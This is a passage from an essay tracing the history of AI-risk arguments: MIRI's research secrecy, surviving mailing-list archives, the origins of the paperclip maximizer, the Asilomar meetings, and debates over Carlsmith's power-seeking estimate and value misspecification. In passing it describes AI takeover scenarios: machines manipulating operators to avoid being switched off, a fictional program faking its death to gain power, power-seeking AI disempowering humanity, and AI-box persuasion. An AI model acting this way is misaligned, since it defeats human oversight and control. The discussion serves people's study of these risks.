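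MIRI's income doesn't clearly show how much secrecy cost it in donations. Donations fell by 12% in 2018, to just over $5.1 million, but the policy became public only in late November. Gifts of cryptocurrency fell by $1.2 million that year, more than the total drop in donations. By 2020 most of MIRI's money came from Open Philanthropy, which gave $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million in support that MIRI listed that year. Someone giving a few hundred dollars has to trust MIRI about its unpublished work, but a large grantmaker can ask to discuss it privately.

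### What became of the private research

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020), Soares reported that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares said he didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Part of the trouble was that they were moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive.

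This report was unusually frank, but it gave outsiders no way to help with the diagnosis. Two years earlier, the LessWrong commenter Charlie Steiner had questioned the basic approach. He argued that recognising cats is complicated, so any system that can do it will be complicated too, whatever foundation its designers choose. Without the research, outsiders couldn't tell whether MIRI had a good answer or whether he had noticed one of the flaws that Soares later wondered about.

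MIRI also kept most of its other research private, and said that the work it published was not representative of the whole. It still published substantial work. In 2020 it highlighted Garrabrant's new mathematical description of agents and their surroundings, and a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel about how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one is considering.

Over the next two years MIRI looked for better plans and published more of its views on strategy. In 2023 it turned to policy and public communication. Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) gave two main reasons. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and policymakers and the public had been more willing to listen than it expected. It now aimed for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, and considered candid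 public communication a good default. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The change makes sense if MIRI had different reasons for withholding research and strategy. A warning has to be public to work, while a new method of building AI might be dangerous in the wrong hands. But the new openness didn't extend to the old research. Bourgon repeated Soares's verdict that the research had largely failed, but gave no technical account of what staff had tried.

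### Secrecy inside MIRI

The case for a closed organisation assumes that people inside it can talk freely. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* describes the ideal, with some approval, as one organisation "open on the inside, closed to the outside", but criticises MIRI for not living up to it.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, gave a much harsher account in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). She recalled MIRI becoming very secretive as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. Many of her colleagues worked on secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. She wrote that managers told researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on, since someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Instead, researchers were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could connect people with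 similar projects.

If Taylor remembers correctly, the rule against researchers asking about each other's projects undermined one of the best reasons for the policy announced a year later. Soares wanted researchers to share ideas internally before worrying about whether they were safe to publish. The rule would have removed much of that benefit and made colleagues less likely to notice mistakes. Taylor left before the announcement, so the rules may have changed by then.

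The secrecy also extended to strategy. Taylor wanted to write a blog post estimating when people would develop advanced AI, but others discouraged her, arguing that a serious public discussion would make it arrive sooner. She later published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge how dangerous they were. The case for withholding such an estimate is much weaker than the case for withholding a new algorithm, because an estimate doesn't tell anyone how to build anything, though it might persuade a company to start trying. Withholding the estimate also protects it from criticism, even though people may be choosing careers based on it.

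Soares replied in the comments that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but had misunderstood some conversations. His example was about a plan for using advanced AI, and he didn't dispute her description of the secrecy rules. Another commenter argued that MIRI was a research organisation and not a campaign group, on the grounds that "it basically hasn't said anything for the last 4 years".

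Much of the argument was about what caused Taylor's severe mental health crisis in 2017. She thought the atmosphere at MIRI had contributed to it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander blamed the influence of a group of her friends who were hostile to MIRI, though he said he lacked hard evidence for all of his claims. Taylor wrote in a later post, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), that readers seemed to think his comment had discredited her, and that Yudkowsky was among those who called her omission of the group's influence a large oversight. The cause of her crisis doesn't settle whether managers told researchers not to ask about each other's work.

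### Did the secrecy work?

MIRI hoped that secrecy would make its research faster and keep dangerous ideas from spreading. The evidence is mildly against the claim that it made research faster, since the main project failed and MIRI gave it up partly because progress was slow. Researchers said they thought more freely in private, but they were describing how the work felt, not its results. An open version of the project might still have failed sooner, or never have started because people were too anxious to pursue it.

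It is harder to judge whether secrecy prevented harm, because critics can't show that the ideas were harmless without seeing them, and MIRI can't identify an accident that its policy prevented. The most impressive AI systems of the following years came from deep learning, the approach that MIRI was trying to replace. By Soares's own reasoning, that makes it less likely that publishing would have sped anything up. But he couldn't have known this in 2018, so the decision may still have been sensible.

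Most likely, MIRI's caution was sincere but added little safety, because the theory didn't lead to a working method that anyone could misuse. Outsiders who knew the subject could test this by reading the abandoned work. In 2020, though, Soares and several colleagues still had some hope for the underlying theory, so they could still give their 2018 reason for keeping it private.

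## What survives of the mailing lists and closed meetings

MIRI deliberately kept its later research private, but many of the gaps in the community's earlier record have more ordinary causes. Members of an email list had agreed not to forward each other's posts, or someone had the old messages on floppy disks and nobody volunteered to sort them. A good deal still survives, enough to check some stories about the early years that used to depend on people's memories.

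### The Extropians archive

In the early 1990s, members of the Extropians list needed a writer's permission to forward a post outside the list. Cromwell (1994), a member, defended this rule on another email list while it was still in force. In *Re: This List--Public, Private, or Other?*, he compared it to the courtesy of not posting private email to a public newsgroup. He also called the Extropians list a "safe-zone", where people could speak their minds without worrying that someone would publish their words on a CD-ROM where their boss could see them.

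By the summer of 1996 the list had new rules and a public archive, and someone asked where to find the older posts. Tim Freeman replied on 2 August, in *History/archive of list* (1996), that he was pretty sure they would never be public. Anyone who put them online would need permission from "a ton of people" or be blamed for not asking, he wrote, so anything of value in them was "essentially lost". Freeman had once asked why the old list was private, and at least one person who knew refused to tell him. He guessed that someone had tried to sell its archives on an early online information market.

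Max More, the Extropy Institute's president, denied the next day that any secrecy was involved. "The list has always been private, but now it's not," he wrote in *Re: History/archive of list* (1996). More used "private" to mean that posts stayed among the subscribers, partly to protect them from their employers, but Freeman suspected that the reasons for the rule were being hidden too. Freeman added that some members thought they could send copyrighted material to a private list because this wasn't publishing it. More doubted that this had been a reason for the policy.

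Robin Hanson's *Old Extropians Archives* (1996) then proposed a way to rescue the old posts. Members would send their private copies and their permission to one volunteer, who would run a program to delete everything by people who hadn't agreed, including quotations. In *Re: Old Extropians Archives* (1996), More replied that he liked the idea and had almost every post from the list's five years, mostly on floppy disks. Later that month, according to *Extropians list archives*, someone who had almost all the posts was still asking who had volunteered.

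By June 1999, the plan seems to have been forgotten. That month a member called Harvey Newstrom told Yudkowsky that nobody had archived the early days of the list. Yudkowsky, who had thought the list began in 1996, was appalled. In his reply, *Re: Nextropians* (1999), much of it in capital letters, he compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria and told Newstrom, "I'm afraid I'm going to have to shoot you now." Newstrom was probably wrong, because More had reported having the old posts less than three years earlier, though they were unpublished.

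#### Reconciling the dates

In March 2012, Luke Muehlhauser wrote in the timeline of early ideas about AI risk in *AI Risk and Opportunity* that the mailing list's subscribers had agreed to keep all discussions from before 1998 private, and that getting permission from everyone involved was "a nearly impossible task". He uploaded the posts he could find from 1998 onward. About a week later, Wei Dai noticed that the same website also had posts from 1996 and 1997, and asked why they were supposed to be private. Muehlhauser answered in May that he had probably got the year wrong.

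Messages from 1996 show that the agreement was real but covered only the posts from 1991 until about the middle of 1996. The new public archive was working by 25 July of that year, which also explains why Yudkowsky thought the list had started then. The membership fee had already ended by about 1995, so for a while strangers could probably join the list but not quote what they read.

Dai also found that the website's settings kept search engines from indexing it, so none of the posts appeared in Google, even though they had been public for up to sixteen years. He made a copy without this restriction and submitted it to Google.

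In March 2026 a programmer released a searchable version of the extropians mailing list, with about 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors. Readers can follow a thread, look up everything one person wrote, and check old jargon in a glossary. The programmer later added the list's successor, which brought the total to 256,000 messages over twenty years, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. The first five years are still missing.

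#### What the missing years might contain

Muehlhauser's timeline suggests that most of the central ideas predate the lost posts. The timeline ends in 1993, and nearly everything on it was in print before the list existed. In 1951 Alan Turing expected thinking machines to surpass human powers quickly and eventually take control. The statistician I. J. Good described what he later called an "intelligence explosion" in 1959, and in 1970 he explained why people couldn't count on switching such a machine off. The machine might recommend its own operators, choosing older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs, and then replace them with robots. In the 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*, a program fakes its own death to gain power in secret.

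Dai doubted that this history was worth Muehlhauser's time. Muehlhauser replied that it could reduce hero worship and show how often people reach the same conclusions independently. He had also hoped to find a good idea he hadn't met before, but found none. His search covered published work, so the private posts could still contain one. They more likely show how people combined these ideas and what objections they raised, which a list of first appearances leaves out.

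The institute's magazine, *Extropy*, has survived better. By July 2017, when the institute's website was slow and broken, Deku-shrub had pieced together most of the issues from 1988 to 1996 (*Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives*, 2017). A reader later offered scans of seven more, which would have left only the second issue missing, but they still weren't online nine months later. Another reader wrote to him and had heard nothing after three months. Deku-shrub explained in 2021 that he checked his messages on the site about once a year.

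Essays on personal web pages are more easily lost. Yudkowsky's 1999 outburst, for example, ends with a link to his FAQ on the meaning of life. The searchable version now puts a second link beside every such address, pointing to the Internet Archive in case a copy survives there.

### SL4

SL4 was public from the start, so its archive needed only someone to keep it online. By early 2011 hardly anyone posted there. One subscriber proposed closing the list and offering all its messages as a download. After a muted response, he wrote again to point out that LessWrong was about a thousand times as active. Other old members didn't mind an end to new posts but wanted to keep linking to individual messages. One of those messages reported on "AI-box" experiments, in which a person playing an AI tries to talk someone else into releasing it.

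The website's address cost about $8 a year, and the subscriber guessed that the site would be gone by 2030. Someone soon posted a copy of it. Dai would have preferred the original email files, which he could load into a searchable Google archive, but his copies went back only to 2002, and Yudkowsky hadn't replied when Dai asked for them a few years earlier. Even a complete SL4 archive would hold only part of Dai's thinking, because he had posted on at least five lists and websites.

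The SL4 site was still up in August 2021, when the AI researcher Richard Ngo offered to pay someone for a more readable version. In the replies to Ngo's *SL4 in more legible format* (2021), a volunteer described downloading every message into a single 128-megabyte file, which crashed Firefox. The list's roughly 21,000 messages have therefore survived, though for many years they were awkward to read in bulk.

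### Dating the paperclip maximizer

People can use these archives to check who had an idea first, or at least narrow it down. A good test case is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which would turn the whole Earth into paperclip factories. It is probably the most famous thought experiment about AI risk, and people have credited both Bostrom and Yudkowsky with it.

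The earliest known mention of a paperclip-making AI is in a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003. He expected hostile AIs to have none of the qualities under discussion except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He used the example in passing and didn't present it as new.

Bostrom's version of the paperclip example appears in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), a short paper for a conference in Germany that began on 28 July. Saved copies of his website show that he put the paper online between 29 July and 5 August. He cited Yudkowsky on two other subjects but credited nobody for the example.

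Yudkowsky's message is therefore more than four months older than the conference. But people usually write conference papers months in advance, so Bostrom may have thought of the example first, or one of them may have mentioned it to the other. Yudkowsky remembers sending an even earlier message to the Extropians list or SL4, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. Nobody appears to have found it in either archive. It is unlikely to be in the lost years of the Extropians list, since Yudkowsky did not know of the list before 1996. He may have sent the message somewhere private, or misremembered it.

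#### How its meaning changed

People have also disagreed about what the example is supposed to show. AI safety researchers now distinguish two ways for an AI to end up with bad goals. In an outer alignment failure, people give it the wrong goal. In an inner alignment failure, they try to give it one goal, but it develops a different one during training. Choosing the goal more carefully could prevent the first kind of failure but not the second.

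Members have rewritten LessWrong's wiki entry *Paperclip Maximizer* several times. An early version credited the idea to Bostrom, a later one to conversations between him and Yudkowsky, and a still later one to Yudkowsky's post to the Extropians list. Editors also renamed the AI a "squiggle maximizer" to suggest tiny, meaningless molecular shapes that nobody would ask for.

| Version | What the example illustrates |
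|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's message, March 2003 | A hostile AI could be very intelligent and have nothing else that people value |
| Bostrom's paper, summer 2003 | An AI can have any goal at all, and well-meaning programmers might give it a terrible one by mistake |
| Early wiki entry | A goal that sounds harmless could lead a powerful AI to destroy humanity |
| Later wiki entry | People give an AI one goal, but it ends up with another that looks completely arbitrary |

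The later entry first stated as fact that the "originally intended lesson" was about inner alignment. An editor then changed this to the more careful claim that Yudkowsky had since said so. This was a good correction, because the line about paperclips in the 2003 message doesn't explain how the AI got its goal. Yudkowsky may well have had inner alignment in mind, but the evidence is what he said years later. Bostrom's paper fits the outer alignment reading better, since it describes programmers making a big mistake in designing the goal system.

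The sources for this dispute include a dated message and a published paper, but some other stories from the period have no known written source.

### The missing report from Asilomar, 2009

Closed meetings usually left fewer records than the lists, even when prominent academics attended. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of 25 researchers on the long-term future of AI. After several months of emails and calls, most of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering, and the AI panel's chairs hoped to produce a similarly clear report that the public could also read.

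They published an interim report that August. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) said the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of AI on a large scale. One of the panel's groups suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". But the report doesn't give that rationale. The closest it comes is a remark that AI scientists themselves found progress somewhat disappointing. A LessWrong reader who looked for the panel's reasons couldn't find them anywhere.

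Goertzel made much the same complaint about the Singularity Institute a year later. Some panellists did recommend research to define "intelligence explosion" more precisely.

The chairs wrote in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that the final report had "not yet been issued", and apparently it never was. The 2012 book *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the interim report with that sentence unchanged. In 2026, AAAI still listed only the chairs' report and the slides from a briefing, probably the one-hour session that six panellists gave in July 2009 at IJCAI, a large AI conference.

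Bart Selman, the other chair, gave a better account of the mood in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a 2015 talk. He recalled that the panel had wanted careful study but saw no great urgency. The warnings had come from outside AI and seemed alarmist. By 2015, he thought, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. This suggests that the panel's confidence in 2009 had depended a good deal on the field's slow progress.

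Even some of the surviving material is damaged. The text on Horvitz's own page about the panel, *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, now breaks off mid-word, and a sentence about coronavirus vaccines appears a few lines later. AAAI's website still has the full text.

### Puerto Rico, 2015, and Asilomar, 2017

Selman gave his talk at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded the year before to reduce large-scale risks from technology, brought together founders of DeepMind, leading academics and people from MIRI and FHI. No journalists attended. Under the usual Chatham House Rule, people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. FLI used a stricter version, under which nobody's talks or statements would be shared without their permission, according to its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

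The public record is still fairly good for the prepared talks. FLI posted slides for 13 of the 17 speakers. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis are among the other four, though they may not have used any. The programme lists a panel on the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky, Vernor Vinge and DeepMind's Shane Legg, but doesn't record what they said. Readers can see what positions the speakers arrived with, but not whether anyone changed their mind.

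The conference's main public results were a list of research priorities and an open letter calling for more work on making AI robust and beneficial. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Horvitz was one of them.

FLI held a larger sequel at Asilomar in January 2017, under an agreement it called the "FrieNDA", presumably a pun on "friend" and "NDA" (nondisclosure agreement). FLI again published only what speakers approved, but this time most of them approved recordings. Every individual talk named in the main schedule in Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) has a video or slides, except Legg's and one on law and policy. A panel on superintelligence with Musk, Hassabis and Bostrom is also on video.

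The workshop before the conference is much less well documented. FLI posted slides from many of its talks but no recordings of its panels. One panel asked whether self-improving AI would lead to a "fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff". In another, Yudkowsky, Dario Amodei and three others discussed what could go wrong with AGI and how to avoid it.

#### Agreement without reasons

The conference also produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. The Future of Life Institute drafted a list, surveyed attendees before the meeting, revised the list and had small groups discuss it at Asilomar. Attendees then voted on each version of each principle, and at least 90% of them supported each principle on the final list, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). That account mentions competing versions of some principles but doesn't include the rejected ones.

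Strong support for a principle can hide disagreement about why it is right. One principle is that, since there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist, agreed with it but was bothered that it seemed to imply superhuman AI might arrive very soon. He worried much more about lost jobs and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, supported the principle because he thought safety researchers should assume that AI will become as capable as possible. Readers know about this difference because FLI interviewed signatories afterwards.

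In *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander described the event as a very successful attempt to make the subject respectable, which the official material leaves out. Researchers could tell their friends they were going to hear about unemployment and biased algorithms, then listen to an afternoon on superintelligence because they happened to be there. Attendees also had conversations that the organisers could not record. Musk, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever were all on the guest list, but some of the best evidence of their plans in those years comes from private papers later released in court.

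People who weren't invited could comment only after the principles were finished. Bill Hibbard, who had been in Puerto Rico, wrote that he, Goertzel or a third colleague could have argued at Asilomar for a strong principle on transparency. In his article *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means of Advanced AI Systems*, he asks developers to be open about what their systems are for and how they work. Blue and Hogan (2024) objected more broadly in *Getting democracy wrong* that invitation-only meetings let the people who build a technology set the terms on which everyone else discusses it. They put attendance at more than 1,000, but FLI's published list has only about 160 names, and a smaller meeting would, if anything, strengthen their objection.

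## Rebuilding the argument in writing after 2012

People now usually learn the case for AI catastrophe from a book or report written after 2012, when people in the community began to set the argument out step by step, rather than from the old mailing lists. These later versions are much easier to criticise than anything available to Goertzel and Karnofsky, but it isn't obvious how they relate to what people believed earlier. A later version might recover an argument that the early believers had but never wrote down, or it might replace theirs with a better one for a similar conclusion. Someone convinced by a replacement has learned something about AI, but not that the early believers had good reasons.

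### The main versions

Muehlhauser and Salamon's "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012) argues that there is a substantial chance people will create human-level AI before 2100, and that if they do, there is a good chance vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. It also argues that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, which Goertzel had found nearly obvious, while a controlled one would benefit people enormously. The chapter added a survey of the evidence on when human-level AI might arrive, but no argument for the Scary Idea.

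Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) named and defended premises that earlier writers had often taken for granted. His orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on which final goals it could have. His instrumental convergence thesis, which builds on Omohundro's 2008 paper, is that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and surviving. He also gave a simple model of takeoff speed, in which an AI's intelligence rises at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. If the AI does most of the work itself, the effort grows with its intelligence, and the rise can become very fast unless improvement gets harder just as quickly.

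The orthogonality thesis doesn't answer Goertzel's objection that nobody was planning to build a random mind. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) noted that Bostrom's wording covers only what is possible in principle. The minds that people actually build could still tend strongly towards certain goals.

Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) rebuilt the argument without assuming that the earlier texts were right. It makes four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, those AIs will pursue large-scale goals of their own, those goals will conflict with human ones, and the AIs will end up controlling humanity's future. Ngo wrote with modern machine learning in mind, and he treated a sudden takeoff as one way people could lose control, not as a premise. Carlsmith thought Ngo's analysis was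 probably the closest to his own of those that existed.

In late 2021 MIRI published transcripts of long online discussions between Yudkowsky, Ngo, Paul Christiano and others, which let strangers read the arguments, though they were still unpolished. In June 2022 Yudkowsky posted "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which has more than forty numbered points. He said he had failed several times to write a well-organised account and was publishing a badly organised one instead. Two of its main claims are that training an AI to behave well doesn't reliably give it the goal its trainers had in mind, and that people will get only one try with an AI powerful enough to kill them. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar case. They stress that companies grow AI systems by training them rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody chooses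 the goals the systems end up with.

Some people, including Ngo in 2019, had said that the arguments were drifting. Carlsmith saw some of this but thought the basic idea had stayed much the same: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if something was wrong with their objectives, they might have reasons to disempower humans. He's right about the basic idea, but it isn't enough to estimate how likely the disaster is. The premises needed for that have changed so much that the later versions are mostly new arguments. Among the early critics, Goertzel had questioned the hard takeoff and Karnofsky the utility function, and by 2021 Carlsmith had written a version that relied on neither.

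### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith came closest to providing the list of premises that Goertzel had asked for. His argument concerns AI that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Such AI also makes and carries out plans, and understands the world well enough to see what it would gain by having power over people. He gave his probability for each step of the argument, assuming the earlier steps are true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all the steps happen by 2070.

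| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to build such AI at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They will have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. AI that won't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than AI that will, but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some AI in use will seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
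| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Readers who disagree with one of Carlsmith's figures can change it and see the effect without guessing what he would say about the other premises. Someone who is almost sure that such AI is coming can raise the first figure to 95%, which increases the total to only 7.5%. Raising the third figure to 90%, because safe AI looks very hard to build, gives 11.6%. Someone who expects governments to stop the damage from spreading might cut the fifth figure to 10%, which lowers the total to 1.3%.

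When he tried low and high figures for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He thought he hadn't defined the premises precisely enough for a prediction market. He also pointed out that most of the people he discussed AI risk with were his friends and colleagues, who were much more worried about it than most people, and that this probably affected his judgement.

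Superforecasters, people with very good records in forecasting tournaments, later gave Carlsmith's fourth premise a probability of 25%, the fifth 5% and the sixth 40%, and put about 1% on all six being true. Those three figures alone multiply to 0.5%, so the 1% can't be the product of the group's answers. This can happen when organisers combine a group's answers separately for each question. Nobody could have found a small inconsistency like this in the conversations Goertzel described.

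In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, at least roughly double his earlier figure. The note gives only the new total, without identifying which premises he had changed his mind about.

Other researchers tried to go further and prove mathematically that agents with many different goals will seek power. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to these proofs and works through two examples, a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares and a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues. He could examine the models' assumptions one at a time because the models had been published.

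### Soares's objection to the method

Soares thought Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he used a shorter, three-premise version of the argument from the appendix of Carlsmith's report. He put the premises at 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

Soares blamed part of the difference on what he called the "multi-stage fallacy". People who want to seem reasonable tend to avoid extreme probabilities. If someone gives roughly even odds to each of six steps, the combined probability is about 1 in 64, or 1.6%, whatever the subject. With three steps it is about 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares worried that it came mostly from how Carlsmith had divided up the argument. He argued that if the early steps come true, they probably have a common cause that makes the later steps much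 more likely, so the later probabilities should be close to 100%.

Soares then tried the six-step version himself, and his total fell from 77% to about 69%. He took this as a sign that he hadn't fully avoided the fallacy either. The drop does support him, since he gave two answers to nearly the same question in one document. But eight points is small compared with the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and his own 69%, so most of their disagreement must have come from something else.

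Soares also pointed out that anyone can use the same method to argue for the opposite conclusion. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy and researchers take it seriously. Multiplying moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% then gives only a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that people would have some chance of surviving even if one of these conditions failed, so they aren't all necessary. He thought that some arguments do need several things to be true, and that his own needed at least three: AI arrives, alignment is hard and people fail to solve it.

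Carlsmith has the stronger argument about form. The danger Soares describes is real, but the remedy is to think harder about how the steps depend on each other, and readers can do that only if someone has written the steps down. Soares could identify the steps whose probabilities he thought were too low because Carlsmith had given a probability for each one.

Their exchange about the fourth and fifth premises was more useful than the argument about method. Carlsmith expected a good number of smaller failures before AI did a trillion dollars of damage. He thought people might respond well enough to prevent damage on that scale, but probably wouldn't. Soares thought that an AI able to do so much damage would probably be able to kill everyone, so people might never get a warning that large. He also doubted that people would respond well to one. He wrote that Covid had been a $10 trillion warning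 about pandemics, and predicted that governments still wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public reaction to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

Soares called Carlsmith's report "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned", but said that his own idea of which AI systems were worth worrying about didn't fit Carlsmith's definition, and that he would use his own. He was therefore partly answering a different question from Carlsmith's when he gave his estimate of 77%.

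One reader said the comments gave him better access to MIRI's strategic viewpoint than he thought he'd had before. Another still couldn't see why anyone was so confident that training would produce an AI with the wrong goals. This reader quoted Yudkowsky's claim, from a recent interview, that it is incredibly hard to make an AI that plans coherently and is willing to let people switch it off, without also giving it a reason to manipulate them into switching it off. Yudkowsky had called this "the hardest part to explain". A third reader didn't understand the claim at all at first, but later wrote a bullet-point version, worked out partly from someone else's summary. In 2021, people were still piecing together an important part of MIRI's case for themselves.

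### The dispute over human values

Carlsmith was mainly describing his own beliefs. Establishing what other people believed years earlier is harder, especially once events seem to have tested those beliefs. In October 2023, about seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that the model's abilities should make MIRI more optimistic, because they were evidence against a claim MIRI had made about human values.

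*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett 2023) is about what Barnett called value identification, which means producing something that people can consult and that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. Many people remember him as arguing that MIRI expected AI not to understand what people want, but he said several times that he was not claiming this. An AI might understand human values perfectly well and still lie about them or say nothing, and then nobody could use its understanding. Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to solving value identification, since it generally gives sensible answers to moral questions and does what people mean. He agreed that making an AI care about those answers was a separate problem, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 had solved it.

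He argued that MIRI had said both value identification and making an AI care would be hard, and that value identification had turned out to be easier than MIRI had suggested.

#### MIRI's replies

Yudkowsky replied under the post that at no point since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what humans would approve of. He considered it straightforward in theory to get something into an AI's predictions, but hard to get it into the AI's preferences. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because it means more has to go into the preferences. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if anyone could build the machine but are no reason to expect that anyone can. He accepted that MIRI hadn't seen GPT-4 coming and so hadn't worded its old explanations to prevent this kind of misreading.

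Soares thought Barnett was using too low a standard. A person can know to call an ambulance for someone in labour without being able to describe a goal that would stay good if a superintelligence pursued it as hard as possible. He also said that choosing a goal was less than a fifth of the problem, and that most of the difficulty was in pointing an AI at any chosen goal.

Rob Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations, including one from a 2016 talk in which Yudkowsky told a story about an AI whose programmers want it to produce smiles. The AI talks to them in good English, asks whether it may inject people with heroin and later realises that they wouldn't like its plans. Bensinger argued that the story is about a pleasant-sounding goal that goes wrong when a powerful AI pursues it, and has nothing to do with poor understanding.

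#### What the older texts contain

The argument predates GPT-4 and the talks that Barnett quoted. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of caring more about dramatic effect than truth. He thought a superintelligence would recognise human expressions at least as well as people do, so smiley faces would never fool it.

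Yudkowsky replied in June 2006 in an email, *Re: Two draft papers*, to SL4 and several other lists. He agreed that even an ordinary neural network could tell a smiling human from a smiley face, but said the examples it learned from wouldn't settle whether it should count the smiley face as a smile. In Hibbard's design, the AI tries to produce whatever it counts as a smile, so sorting the examples the wrong way gives it the wrong goal.

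This email is good evidence for MIRI. A critic had taken Yudkowsky to mean that an AI would fail to recognise something, and he explained that this wasn't his point. He wrote this seventeen years before GPT-4, so he wasn't revising his argument in response to it. The email also supports Barnett, because it warns that an AI will draw the boundaries of a human concept in the wrong place. Other texts that the two sides rely on also contain evidence for both.

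| Text | In favour of Barnett | In favour of MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's email, 2006 | The AI may not classify things as people hope | It can easily tell them apart |
| Yudkowsky's essay on wishes, 2007 | A safe wish has to include all of human morality | The device granting the wish has no understanding, so the danger doesn't come from misunderstanding |
| *Magical Categories*, 2008 | The "real problem" is communicating a concept such as "good" | An AI that learned exactly what a smile is would still do terrible things |
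| Soares's paper on value learning, 2016 | Extracting preferences safely is "no easy task" | A machine that understands its designers' intentions may not act on them |
| Soares's talk, 2017 | Designing a good way to learn values is critical work | So is connecting the result to what the AI does |

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) caused the most trouble. Yudkowsky describes an "Outcome Pump", a device that resets time until it gets the outcome its user specified. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The user can't give the device instructions in English, so they show it a photograph of her and ask for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. Forbidding explosions doesn't help, because then she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller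 than an entire human morality."

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the 2007 essay, saying that people were misrepresenting it as a claim about what a superintelligence couldn't understand, and that its example isn't about an AI at all. The device in the example certainly isn't an AI, but the essay also discusses more and less intelligent genies, and one LessWrong reader reasonably found it implausible that the essay wasn't a parable about AI. The note is evidence of what Yudkowsky thought in 2024, and readers have to judge the essay by its own words.

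#### What the record supports

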